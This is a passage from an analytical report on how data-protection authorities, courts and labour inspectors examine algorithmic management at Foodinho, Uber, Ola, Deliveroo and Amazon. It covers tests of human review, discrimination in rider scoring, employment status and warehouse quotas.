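The Garante doubted that a reviewer had anything to decide in some kinds of deactivation. The cases Foodinho listed included riders with accounts in several cities, where it had already closed at least one account for fraud, and riders who used two accounts in different places at once. They also included suspected bots, such as an account that booked slots on different days within one second. Foodinho told the Garante that its operations team checked the data manually, but gave no evidence that these checks influenced the decision.

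The Garante was right to ask for that evidence, but it went too far in suggesting that such cases leave no room for judgement. A reviewer could ask whether two riders' records had been confused, whether somebody had stolen a rider's identity or whether the system had recorded the wrong time. Foodinho's facial recognition had already produced false failures because of faults in the app. The Garante also included a category called "Other" in its list of doubtful cases. Foodinho used it for situations that fitted none of its standard descriptions, where a human would seem most necessary.

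Much of the Garante's reasoning depends on who has the burden of proof. The GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles, and Foodinho controlled the logs. An authority can therefore treat a claim of human review as unproven if the company supplies only an assurance and a flawed report. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise benefit from keeping poor records.

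However, the evidence is stronger for some findings than for others. Foodinho itself described how the software imposed blocks, and nobody showed that a person set the scores or assigned the orders. A Turin court independently held in March 2024 that the scoring system was fully automated. The Garante found only that some types of deactivation involved no significant human contribution.

It also found the safeguards inadequate. Riders could complain about their customer ratings, but the app did not tell them which customer or order a rating came from. Foodinho supplied no information on how it handled these complaints or how many succeeded.

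### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber gave a more specific account of its human reviewers than Foodinho did. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, Uber's software looked for signs of fraud and its risk team then examined the case. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The district court ruled against the four drivers on this point.

The appeal court reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, so the deactivations counted as solely automated. WageIndicator records that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber had also told them that its decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Reviewers who never hear from the driver can check whether the data match the software's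 flag, but may be unable to discover an innocent explanation.

The value of requiring two employees to agree depends on whether they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm half of all false alarms. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only a quarter. If both trust the same fraud signal, or the second follows the first, the proportion stays close to half. An inspector should therefore ask whether the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and how often the two disagree.

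The court also treated other systems as automated decision-making, including Ola's fraud probability score and the systems that allocated rides, set prices and rated drivers. Human review was a less natural defence here because an app matches a driver with a passenger in seconds. According to WageIndicator, a central question in the Ola case was whether the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on drivers. A court needs evidence about work and income to answer that question, whereas the dispute over deactivations depended on what Uber's employees had done.

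The drivers did not win everything, because the court refused one driver's request and limited the right to an explanation to decisions made by software alone. The SCHUFA judgment came eight months later, and a driver could now use it to argue that a fraud score is itself the automated decision if staff nearly always defer to it, even when they carry out a real review.

Uber lost the argument about human review, and in October 2023 it incurred a 584,000-euro penalty for failing to explain the automated deactivations. The penalty was to grow by 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). In its 2026 collective action over pay and ride allocation, Worker Info Exchange International argues that Uber cannot rely on any of the exceptions in Article 22, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v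 Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

### How to test a human review

These cases suggest five tests, which work best in combination. Authorities have tried most of them at least in part.

| Test | What the inspector collects | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Every decision, including those with no operator, with its time, reason and software version | Partly: the Garante obtained total counts and exposed the filter, but reports no split between operators and software |
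| Override rates | How often reviewers reject the software's recommendation, and how often appeals succeed | Partly: the CJEU noted how often low scores led to refusal, and the Garante considered a count of manual changes |
| Time per case | The time each reviewer spent on each case, including the busiest periods | Partly: the Garante compared peaks in document checks with the experts' own limit |
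| Reviewers' authority | Instructions, training, system permissions and the information on their screens | Partly: the Garante found no instructions for call-centre staff who deactivated riders |
| Seeded errors | Reviewers' responses to cases that inspectors know to be wrong | The Garante reports no such test |

An inspector needs the logs first because the other calculations depend on them. The inspector should write the query that extracts them, or at least read it, and check that its total matches a separate count from the live system. The logs should include cases in which the software raised an alert and the reviewer took no action, because a list of closed accounts alone will make it look as if reviewers always agreed with the software.

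A low override rate can mean that reviewers approve whatever the software flags, or that the software makes few mistakes. Appeal results help to distinguish the two. Suppose the software flags 1,000 accounts, reviewers reject 10 of the flags, and riders later get 150 of the closed accounts back on appeal. If all these corrections were right, the software made at least 160 mistakes and the reviewers caught 10 of them, or about 6%. The true figure could be lower, because some riders with a good case never appeal.

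It is easier to check whether reviewers have the authority to overrule a system than whether they use it. The system's permissions show whether a reviewer can reject a recommendation, and the reviewer's targets show whether doing so is discouraged. In its final order, the Garante required Foodinho to train its operators and let them ignore the algorithm's output, to counter a possible tendency to rely on it automatically, which psychologists call automation bias. Reviewers may have this bias without knowing it, so interviews alone are not enough to detect it.

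A small experiment could test whether reviewers make their own decisions. Inspectors would give them past cases and hide the software's recommendation in half of them, chosen at random. If reviewers closed 80% of accounts when they saw a recommendation to close and 30% when that recommendation was hidden, it would be changing the outcome in about half of those cases. If the two figures were similar, the company would have good evidence that its reviewers decided independently of the software.

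Inspectors can seed errors among the cases under review to test whether reviewers notice them. Airports do something similar when they add images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether security staff spot them. At a delivery platform, inspectors could create fictional riders, so that no real rider would lose work, and put them in the normal queue with a false reason for deactivation, such as an "expired" document that is still valid or a second account that belongs to someone else with the same name.

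A small test can expose very poor review. If reviewers miss all of 20 seeded errors, they are unlikely to normally catch more than about 14% of errors of that kind, because a higher rate would produce such a result less than one time in 20. With 60 errors and no catches, the limit falls to about 5%. A good result is harder to interpret, because reviewers who know that inspectors are watching will probably take more care. The company's managers should therefore agree to the test without telling the reviewers when it will happen. The errors should also vary in difficulty, since an employee who notices a wrong date may still miss that a rider's phone reported the wrong location.

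## Judging what a system is set to achieve and whom it disadvantages

A score can be unfair whoever makes the final decision. If a formula favours riders who work on Saturday nights, a reviewer who checks every score will still put those riders first. Italian courts ruled against two delivery companies, Deliveroo in Bologna in 2020 and Foodinho in Palermo in 2023, over scores that decided which riders could book shifts first. Neither ruling mentions any examination of code. The judges relied on the criteria the companies had disclosed, on the companies' documents and arguments and, in Bologna, on witnesses.

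### Reading an aim from what a system rewards

Companies usually describe the aim of a system in general terms. Foodinho argued in court in Palermo that its excellence score served only to regulate access to the booking calendar, so that everyone could receive deliveries on objective criteria. The judge looked at what raised a rider's score: deliveries and good customer ratings, which rewarded the more efficient riders, and working weekend dinners and a clean attendance record, which rewarded the more reliable ones. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) concluded that Foodinho had put riders in competition with one another and offered better opportunities to the more productive and available ones.

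The Florence weights support that reading, since deliveries and customer ratings together made up 78% of the score. A company that mainly wanted everyone to get some work might have given priority to riders who had recently worked the fewest hours. Foodinho's stated aim explains why some riders got access to shifts before others, but not why the most productive riders came first.

The Garante went further and concluded from the same components that Foodinho had set them up to reduce the work of riders who refuse jobs, which Italian law forbids. The components show that refusing jobs could disadvantage a rider, which may be enough for a breach, but they are weak evidence that Foodinho chose them to punish refusals. Refusing orders lowers the number of deliveries, which carried the most weight in Florence, but so does choosing to work fewer hours. A rider who refuses one order and quickly gets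 another may lose almost nothing.

An inspector who looks only at the weights can also misjudge what matters in practice. If almost every rider turns up for every booked slot, the no-show component will hardly separate riders, even with a large weight. The inspector therefore needs to know how much riders differ on each component.

### Effects, justification and the burden of proof

A court can apply discrimination law without deciding what the company intended. Italy's Legislative Decree 216/2003, which implements an EU directive on equal treatment at work, covers religion, personal beliefs, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of one of these traits. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule can put people with one of these traits at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves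 a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The people who bring the case need not prove intent. This matters for scoring systems because a company can disadvantage riders of a certain religion without knowing anyone's religion. The word "can" in the definition allowed unions to sue both companies without naming a rider who had lost a shift. The decree also covers access to self-employed work, so neither court had to decide whether riders were employees. Both courts treated union activity as an expression of personal beliefs, as Italy's highest court had done.

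The burden of proof shifts to the company once the claimants present facts, which may include statistics, from which a court can presume discrimination. The company must then prove that there was no discrimination or that its rule was justified. Lawyers call this a partial reversal because the claimants must still present enough evidence to raise the presumption. A union that argued only that algorithms are often biased would not meet that requirement.

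The rule makes sense because the company has the formula and the records. It also gives the company a reason to disclose them, since a company that explains nothing may lose the case. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, describes the bans on discrimination as a powerful way to get employers to disclose their algorithms.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

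Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book the following week's sessions each Monday. The company gave them access to the calendar in three groups, based on their statistics. The Tribunale di Bologna (2020) heard from one rider who had been in all three groups.

| Calendar opens | Riders admitted | Hours the rider could typically book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The top 15% | Up to 40 a week |
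| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

Deliveroo measured riders' reliability and participation over 14 days of work. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, and the app checked their location. Participation depended on how often a rider was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday.

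Three local unions argued that this penalised strikes. A rider who missed a booked session to strike lost reliability, and could also lose participation if the session fell on a weekend evening. The rider might then drop into a later group and get less work in the following weeks. The same could happen to a rider who had a fever or a sick child. Deliveroo recorded all of them in the same way as someone who didn't feel like working. The judge held that treating different situations the same way is typical of indirect discrimination.

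Deliveroo replied that riders could avoid any penalty by logging in and then refusing every order. That would have required strikers to travel to their place of work and sick riders to leave home. Deliveroo also pointed out that riders could cancel a session before it began. The judge answered that cancelling in advance would give the company time to replace the strikers, and that Italian law permits strikes without notice.

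Deliveroo denied that a late cancellation damaged a rider's statistics, but it warned riders on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them. The rider who had been in all three groups testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo's witness first denied any effect on the statistics, then accepted that a late cancellation might occasionally reduce participation.

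Deliveroo could have settled the question by explaining its calculation, but never did. The judge held that the company should have supplied this proof because only it had the information, and found that late cancellations could harm riders. The unions' case rested on documents and testimony as well as Deliveroo's silence, and without the calculation the company had little evidence to rebut it.

The most damaging evidence was that Deliveroo corrected a rider's statistics if an accident had prevented the rider from working consecutive shifts, or if its own system had crashed. Staff did this with a program that simulated attendance at the missed session. The company had argued that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders were absent, but these corrections proved that it could take reasons into account when it chose to.

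The court had no figures comparing strikers' rankings with those of other riders. It hardly needed them for strikers, because the rule lowered the reliability score of anyone who missed a booked session. A union official, speaking for one of the parties, added that riders were reluctant to strike for fear of losing future work. The judge thought the same reasoning applied to disabled riders and carers, but heard no evidence of how often they missed sessions. The decree's list of protected traits does not include short illnesses or caring duties, and the formal finding of indirect discrimination refers to workers who take part in union action.

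The court awarded the unions 50,000 euros, although Deliveroo had abandoned the ranking two months before the ruling. The case later became known by the name of the wrong algorithm, Frank. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* is subtitled "Frank is a discriminatory algorithm", but Deliveroo had told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics. An inspector who had asked for documents about Frank might have missed the ranking.

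### Foodinho's score in Palermo

In Palermo, local branches of the same three unions challenged three of the four components of Foodinho's excellence score, but not the fourth, customer ratings. They had already won the disclosure order of June 2023, in a case the Tribunale di Palermo described as essentially preparatory to this one. The sequence fits De Petris's (2024) argument that transparency rights are central to effective protection against algorithmic discrimination.

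Foodinho first objected that the alleged discrimination was hypothetical, because the unions had identified no victim and produced no statistics. The judge replied that the law lets unions challenge collective discrimination even when nobody can immediately identify the workers it harms. The practice need only have a real potential to cause harm.

Foodinho then denied that a low score was a disadvantage, arguing that the score affected only the booking of slots and that few slots filled up. The judge considered choosing one's hours first an advantage in itself, and pointed out that a rare disadvantage is still a disadvantage. Foodinho had also undermined its own argument by defending the no-show component as a protection for other riders, which makes sense only if slots are scarce. The table it had supplied to the Garante showed many full slots, so "few" was probably an understatement.

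The judge found the components for deliveries and high-demand hours discriminatory because age, disability, or personal or family circumstances prevent some riders from working as much or at those times. Foodinho did not know which riders these were. In the judge's view, a company that makes workers compete for shifts may not deliberately ignore such differences.

The judge also accepted that Jewish riders who observe the Sabbath had fewer high-demand hours available, but thought that Muslims, Adventists and Christians were apparently unaffected. This part of the ruling is imprecise. The Sabbath ends at nightfall on Saturday, so in winter an observant Jewish rider could work the Saturday dinner shift. Adventists keep a Sabbath from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday, so they face nearly the same conflict in summer. Comparing shift times with sunset times over the year would have shown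 who lost hours and when.

The third component, no-shows, penalised riders who stayed away from a booked slot because of a strike. Foodinho argued that it counted for only 5% of the score and that strikers could check in and refuse orders without penalty. The judge compared this to going to work and then refusing to work. Staying at home is equally lawful, and a company cannot choose how its workers strike.

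The Garante's evidence casts further doubt on Foodinho's suggestion. A striker who followed it would reassign every order in the slot and so lose the slot's "guaranteed" status. But riders could cancel a slot without penalty until one minute before it began. The ruling does not address this rule, which would have protected most sick riders. The rule also weakens the comparison with Bologna, because a strike announced one minute in advance leaves a company little time to find replacements.

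The ruling cites no statistics comparing groups of riders. The findings on strikes and, with the qualification above, the Sabbath follow fairly directly from the rules. The finding on age depends on the assumption that older riders make fewer deliveries, and the judge gave no evidence for it. ANSA (2023) accurately reported that the court had found the system discriminatory against disabled and older riders, but readers could easily have assumed that somebody had measured the difference.

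The court ordered Foodinho to adopt a plan to remove the discriminatory effects and to pay the unions 40,000 euros. The unions had also requested an assessment of the system's impact, but the court refused to order one because discrimination law gave it no power to do so.

### Two riders in Florence

A calculation for two riders shows how these components work together. It uses the Florence weights, each of which turns a mark into points. The first rider works normally, including at weekends. The second is just as reliable and gets the same customer ratings, but was ill for part of the period and cannot work on weekend evenings.

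| Component | Weight | First rider | Second rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 45% | 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 | 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 |
| No-shows | 5% | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Customer rating | 33% | 4 × 0.33 = 1.32 | 4 × 0.33 = 1.32 |
| High-demand shifts | 17% | 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 | 0 × 0.17 = 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | 4.67 | 2.47 |

The second rider is 2.20 points behind. Deliveries account for 1.35 points of the gap, weekend evenings for 0.85, and missed bookings and unhappy customers for none.

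The example simplifies the effect of illness. The score includes only days on which a rider used the platform, so days of complete absence may not count. The low mark for deliveries would then have to come from days when the rider worked briefly or slowly. The example also leaves out the extra weight Foodinho gave to recent days, which would make an illness last week lower the score more than one three weeks ago.

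Foodinho next stretched the totals across the city:

new score = 5 × (rider's total − lowest total) ÷ (highest total − lowest total)

If these two riders had the highest and lowest totals in Florence, they would end up with 5 and 0. The formula magnifies differences most where riders' totals are close together. In a city where totals range from 4 to 5, it multiplies every difference by five, so totals of 4.4 and 4.6 become 2 and 3.

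Stretching the totals does not change the order of the riders, so it matters only if the company uses the size of the score, for example by opening the calendar early to everyone above 4. But Foodinho also stretched each component before adding them up, and this can change the order. Suppose customer ratings in a city range only from 4.8 to 5. The lowest-rated rider gets 0 and the highest-rated gets 5, so with a weight of 33%, a 0.2 difference in ratings adds 1.65 points to the total. Without stretching, it would add 0.07. The highest-rated rider could be three marks behind the lowest-rated on deliveries, which lowers the total by 1.35 points, and still finish ahead.

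A low score may also lead to another low score. A rider with a low score chooses from the slots that are left, which may bring fewer orders and so a lower mark for deliveries in the next period. A rider who recovers from an illness could therefore remain among the last to choose slots for some time.

### Testing for disadvantage in data

A data protection authority with access to Foodinho's database could have measured much of what the Palermo judge had to infer. An authority should first measure what riders lost, such as early access to the calendar, booked hours and high-demand slots, because a lower score matters only if it leads to such a loss.

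The choice of comparison group can decide a case. The Palermo unions also challenged Foodinho's facial recognition system because the number of failed attempts it allowed varied by city, from 6 in Padua to 18 in L'Aquila, with 8 in Palermo. The judge rejected the claim, partly because riders in different cities do not compete for the same shifts, and partly because the limit depended on where riders worked, not where they came from. The right comparison for the excellence score is also between riders in the same city.

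Combining data from different cities can even reverse the result. Suppose that in a busy city 30% of older riders and 50% of younger ones get the slots they want, while in a quiet city 80% and 90% do. Older riders do worse in both. But if four-fifths of the older riders work in the quiet city and four-fifths of the younger ones in the busy city, the combined figures are 70% for older riders and 58% for younger ones.

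Looking only at current riders can also hide a disadvantage. If 100 disabled riders sign up and 40 leave after months of poor shifts, the remaining 60 may look much like everyone else. An inspector should therefore follow everyone who signed up. Foodinho's count of "active" riders would be a reasonable start because it included anyone who had delivered at least one order since January 2022, but it would miss people who registered and never got an order.

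A company may respond to a gap by comparing only riders with the same number of deliveries. This could make the gap disappear without making the system fairer, because the number of deliveries is one of the disputed criteria and depends partly on the shifts that earlier scores allowed a rider to book.

The hardest practical problem is that companies often lack data on protected traits, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on health, religion and union membership. Foodinho had more of this data than the Palermo ruling suggests. It held riders' identity documents, so it could have compared age groups. When riders had accidents at work, it blocked their accounts and recorded the circumstances and the medical prognosis. The Garante could have compared injured riders' scores before and after their accidents, but no such analysis appears in its decision.

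For religion or caring duties, an independent researcher could run a voluntary survey, link the answers to riders' scores and give the company only the results for each group. Riders who feel wronged may be more likely to answer, so the survey should also record how many declined. Strikes are easier to study because their dates are public. An analyst could look for riders who missed booked slots on a strike day and see how their access to shifts changed afterwards, though some will have been ill rather than on strike.

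Customer ratings need a separate test. Foodinho assured riders that its criteria did not take account of protected traits, even indirectly, but the Garante warned that ratings can depend on how customers perceive a rider. If customers are slightly prejudiced against one group, stretching the ratings can turn a small difference into a large one.

An analyst could test for this by comparing the groups' ratings for deliveries with similar delays, distances and restaurants, using data the company has to supply. A remaining gap would suggest bias, but could also reflect differences the data do not capture, such as how politely riders speak to customers.

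An inspector can also recalculate past scores without a disputed component. If Florence had dropped high-demand shifts and increased the other weights in proportion, the two riders in the example would have scored 4.60 and 2.98, and the gap would have shrunk from 2.20 to 1.63. Doing this for every rider would show which groups' scores the component had lowered. The result is only an estimate, because riders would have behaved differently under different rules.

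### The companies' justifications

Delivery companies have a serious argument for rewarding reliability. Demand peaks at weekend dinners, and when a rider fails to appear, customers wait for food that loses its value as it gets cold. In principle, a court could accept some disadvantage to particular groups if the company needed the ranking to solve this problem.

Neither company made that case properly. Deliveroo mainly argued that recording missed sessions was legitimate because riders were self-employed. The Tribunale di Bologna found this argument abstract and unsupported by evidence. Deliveroo added that its system helped riders as a whole by freeing sessions that others had cancelled. The judge did not object to encouraging early cancellation, but wanted riders who had missed a session or cancelled late to be able to give a legally protected reason. Deliveroo also argued that booking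 was optional because riders could log in whenever there was room, but the rider who testified said there never was any.

Foodinho consistently presented the score's components as measures to benefit riders. The judge in Palermo said that the company had referred to its freedom to run a business only in general terms and had identified no organisational need. A benefit to some riders could not justify the score, because those riders were competing with the ones it disadvantaged.

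Foodinho did much better on facial recognition, where it had a specific aim. It wanted to stop people from handing their accounts to others, a practice linked to the illegal exploitation of labour, and it had based each city's limit on the account transfers it detected there. The judge found the measure appropriate and proportionate. A year later, however, the Garante banned the facial scans because no Italian law authorised this use of biometric data.

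Deliveroo could have defended the excellence score better with figures on how many weekend slots went unfilled without it. It would also have had to explain why milder measures were not enough, such as paying riders more for weekend dinners or disregarding absences for which they had a good reason. It was particularly hard for Deliveroo to claim that it could not disregard such absences, because it already made exceptions for accidents and system failures.

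### Bad effects and bad aims

The Bologna unions also suggested a motive, alleging that Deliveroo had introduced its ranking around the time of its riders' first strikes, in 2017 and 2018. The judge did not need to decide whether this was true, and classified the discrimination as indirect. Carinci classifies the same case as direct discrimination on union grounds. The difference matters because a company generally cannot defend direct discrimination by pointing to a business need.

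The evidence in the ruling fits the judge's classification better. Deliveroo deliberately ignored most reasons for absence, and it must have realised that strikers would lose priority. But it treated riders with a fever the same way, which suggests indifference at least as much as hostility to strikes. The timing of the ranking is suspicious, but a growing company might have introduced one then anyway.

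An inspector would need other evidence to establish a hostile aim. Internal messages about strikes would be the most direct. A change in the weights shortly after a strike would also be evidence, especially if the company had no other reason for it. So would a rule that excused every common type of absence except strikes. The inspector could ask which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them.

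Showing that a criterion disadvantages some workers is usually enough to make a company change it. Proof that the company intended this would call for closer supervision afterwards, because a company that wants to discourage strikes could remove the no-show component and get the same result with another.

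## What labour inspectors check: employment status, hours, work pace and safety

In a dispute between Deliveroo and Italy's social security authorities, a Milan court cited the ranking that the Bologna court had found discriminatory, along with GPS tracking and the app's instructions, as evidence that the company organised its riders' work. Labour inspectors often use features of algorithmic management, such as rankings, warnings and delivery deadlines, as evidence of who controls the work. They can usually establish that these features exist and what consequences they have without examining the code. They have found it much harder to prove that the pace a system sets injures people.

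### Signs of an employer

Labour inspectors collect evidence on whether a rider is an employee, but they usually cannot settle the question themselves, because a court decides when the platform contests their conclusion. *Actions by labour and social security inspectorates*, a case study from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes what they look for: who assigns the tasks, who monitors and evaluates the work, and who imposes penalties. Under a recommendation of the International Labour Organization, they should go by the facts of the work and the pay, regardless of the contract's wording.

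Spain's inspectorate turned these general questions into a procedure. Before 2017 its regional offices acted mainly on workers' complaints, approached platforms in different ways and often reached different results. The inspectorate then wrote an internal guide that drew on earlier cases, information from unions and the platforms' websites. The guide's indicators include how a platform recruits, whether it tracks hours and location, what price it charges, how customers' ratings affect a rider and what happens to someone who declines an order.

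Inspectors also look for "recommendations" that are really instructions. A message suggesting that riders work on Saturday evening is much closer to an order if those who ignore it lose their place in the booking queue. An inspector can check for this by comparing the messages several riders received with the slots they could book afterwards.

In 2019 and 2020, Spanish inspectors identified 11,013 falsely self-employed workers on a single platform. According to a news report that EU-OSHA cites, the platform was Glovo and the inspectorate demanded 16.2 million euros, or nearly 1,500 euros per worker. For 2020–2021, Spanish officials counted more than 650 inspections and 20,000 reclassified workers. The periods overlap, so the two worker totals cannot be added together.

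The Glovo cases predate Spain's Rider Law of 2021, which presumes that delivery riders are employees if a platform manages the service or their working conditions through an algorithm. The inspectors therefore worked without this presumption, which should make later cases easier.

The Spanish guide is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether its indicators are good. The secrecy makes sense because, according to EU-OSHA, some platforms keep changing the information on their websites and in their apps, and allegedly even their algorithms, to avoid signs of control. Inspectors also have to save dated copies of messages, screens and terms, because a platform may have removed the evidence by the time a court hears the case.

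Belgian inspectors relied mainly on people's accounts in their 18-month investigation of Deliveroo, interviewing 115 current and former riders in depth. In December 2021 the first court ruled that the riders were self-employed, and an appeal court reversed that ruling two years later. Interviews can reveal how riders understand a system and what they fear from it, which no database contains. They are weaker evidence of what the system does, since a rider who got fewer orders after refusing one may be wrong about the reason.

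In Italy, inspectors can win employee protections for riders without proving that they are employees. Under Article 2 of Legislative Decree 81/2015, the rules for employees also apply to self-employed people whose work is continuous, mainly personal and organised by the client. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, applied the article to riders again in ruling 28772/2025, filed in October 2025. Falasca and Prioschi report in *Riders, the ruling* that the company assigned deliveries through an algorithm it had devised and managed, and that riders had to complete each delivery within 30 minutes to avoid penalties. The court considered this enough to prove that the company organised the work. On that reasoning, it does not matter how the algorithm chose between riders.

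The company pointed out that the riders used their own bicycles, as self-employed people do. The judges found this irrelevant because Article 2 leaves the contract a self-employed one and changes only the rules that apply to it. To decide whether the work was continuous, they also considered the shifts riders had offered to work, as well as those they had worked. The company could give a delivery to someone else, so a month with few deliveries did not prove that a rider had been unavailable.

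A deadline with a penalty would be weak evidence of employment on its own, because businesses also impose deadlines on independent couriers. Here the company also decided who got each order and did not let riders send someone else. An independent courier firm would normally make both decisions itself.

### Counting hours

In the Milan case, Italy's social security institute, INPS, and its workplace accident insurer, INAIL, concluded in February 2021 that Deliveroo's riders had been entitled to employee protections from January 2016 to October 2020. In April Deliveroo received a demand for 68,160,875.05 euros in unpaid contributions. Eurofound (2025) reports that about 60,000 riders were affected, so the demand averaged roughly 1,136 euros per rider.

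Deliveroo replied that riders decided whether and when to work, could refuse any order, chose their own routes and could work for competitors. The court accepted that riders could choose when to make themselves available, but held that this freedom ended once they logged in and took an order. From then on, the app required them to confirm when they had reached the restaurant, collected the food and delivered it, while GPS tracked them. In ruling 3237/2023 the court upheld the inspectors' finding that employee protections applied.

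The court rejected the inspectors' calculation, which relied on a rule that treats part-time workers as full-time when the employer lacks the required proof of part-time work. It considered this incompatible with the riders' freedom to choose how much to work. Deliveroo owed contributions only for the hours actually worked, which the court measured from login to logout.

In the Bologna case, riders in Deliveroo's top group worked up to 40 hours a week, while those in the last group worked one or two. If full-time work means 40 hours, the inspectors' assumption was about right for the busiest riders and at least 20 times too high for the last group. The court's method is clearly more accurate if the logs are complete.

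Login time includes waiting, which platforms often prefer to leave out. When Binns and colleagues analysed the records of British Uber drivers, including waiting time reduced the drivers' calculated average hourly pay by almost half. An inspector who accepted a platform's narrower count could therefore miss pay below the legal minimum. But login time can also count the same hour twice if a rider is waiting for orders on two apps. Inspectors would need both companies' logs to find the overlap and a rule for dividing it between the companies.

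The full-time rule gave employers a reason to keep proof of shorter hours. Without that rule, a platform could even benefit from having lost its login records, because inspectors would struggle to establish how much anyone worked. Inspectors should therefore copy the logs at the start of an inspection and check a sample against riders' phones and payment records.

### What Amazon's scanners recorded in France

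Warehouse workers are usually employees already, so authorities can start with how a company monitors them and how fast they must work. The most detailed European decision came from France's data protection authority, the CNIL. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses use a handheld scanner to store, collect or pack items, and each scan adds to a record of their productivity, quality of work and inactivity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, the scanners fed 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see the time of each scan, a worker's latest error, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

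CNIL inspected Amazon's French offices and two warehouses in November 2019 and fined the company 32 million euros in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three of Amazon's indicators as unlawful. Two years later France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, described the indicators differently and found all three lawful, as PPC Land reports.

| Indicator | CNIL's description | The Council of State's description |
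|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | An item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | A signal of possible storage errors, used in only one of four "direct" tasks |
| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | More than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity during a direct task, leaving legal breaks unaffected |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner inactive for between one and ten minutes | Inactivity immediately before and after scheduled breaks |

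The first indicator flagged people for working faster than the equivalent of 48 items a minute, because hurried workers put things in the wrong place. CNIL objected to its precision, since the system monitored to the nearest second every item a worker stored. It also objected that the other two indicators could oblige workers to justify any interruption, however short. It accepted that Amazon needed close monitoring for quality and safety, but thought the company's many other real-time indicators were enough.

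Amazon replied that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain quickly, not to control every movement. According to SecurityWeek, it still promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the threshold for idle-time warnings from 10 to 30 minutes.

The Council of State held that the speed signal imposed no pace on anyone and that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses. A German court had also found Amazon's monitoring at a German warehouse lawful. The Council's two points are reasonable, but the third indicator is harder to judge because descriptions of it differ so much. If the system records every pause of more than a minute, it records visits to the toilet, but if it looks only at the minutes around a scheduled break, it mainly detects breaks that run long. An inspector could settle this by leaving one scanner idle for four minutes in the middle of a shift and another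 for four minutes after a break, then checking what appears on the supervisor's screen.

Amazon kept all the indicators for every worker for 31 days, and the Council of State did agree with CNIL that the company had not shown why it needed each of them for so long. CNIL had suggested that weekly totals would be enough to plan work, assess people and identify training needs. The court reduced the fine to 15 million euros, six years after the inspection.

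The judges upheld the storage finding partly because it was easier to prove. Amazon had to justify keeping the data, so CNIL only had to establish what the company stored and for how long. For the three indicators, the judges had to weigh the company's interests against the intrusion on workers. Neither decision settled whether the pace of work in the warehouses was safe.

### Undisclosed quotas in California

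California's Warehouse Quotas law makes work pace easier for inspectors to check. Since 2022, it has required employers to give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it. The law also forbids quotas that are dangerous or keep people from taking breaks or using the toilet, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

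In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give such notice at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. The penalties totalled $5,901,700, with about $4.7 million for the Moreno Valley warehouse and $1.2 million for the one in Redlands (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). KQED reports that the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers between October 2023 and March 2024, so the penalty was about $2,000 per worker.

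Amazon appealed. It said "we don't have fixed quotas" (Fortune, 2024) and that it judges individuals over time against the performance of their whole site. But Carrie Stone told CalMatters (2024) that anyone who missed their rate would get a write-up or a "verbal coaching". The Labor Commissioner criticised Amazon's system of comparing workers with their peers, according to *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* (Smith, 2024).

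Both accounts could be true. Suppose a company warns the slowest five of 100 workers each week. In the first week, those five all handle fewer than 80 items an hour. The next week everyone else speeds up, and the slowest five now include anyone below 90. A worker who keeps up a steady 85 is safe in the first week and receives a warning in the second. The company has not set a required speed, but the worker still has to reach a certain speed and cannot know it in advance. Stretching Foodinho's scores had a similar effect, because a rider's result depended on how the other riders in the city had done.

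An inspector can look for such a threshold by comparing Amazon's scanner data with its disciplinary records, without knowing the code that produced the warnings. If nearly everyone below a certain pace in a given week received a warning and almost nobody above it did, Amazon was enforcing a quota in practice. If workers with the same pace often had different outcomes, its claim to judge performance more broadly would be more convincing.

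The state can enforce the notice requirement without proving that the pace hurt anyone, but a company can comply by announcing an exhausting quota. To stop that, inspectors have to use the law's safety provisions, which do require evidence of harm.

### Linking pace to injuries in Washington State

Washington's Department of Labor & Industries tried to prove that repetitive work at high speed put people at risk of injury at three Amazon sites. It made this allegation in four citations, two for a warehouse in DuPont and one each for a warehouse in Kent and a delivery station in Sumner.

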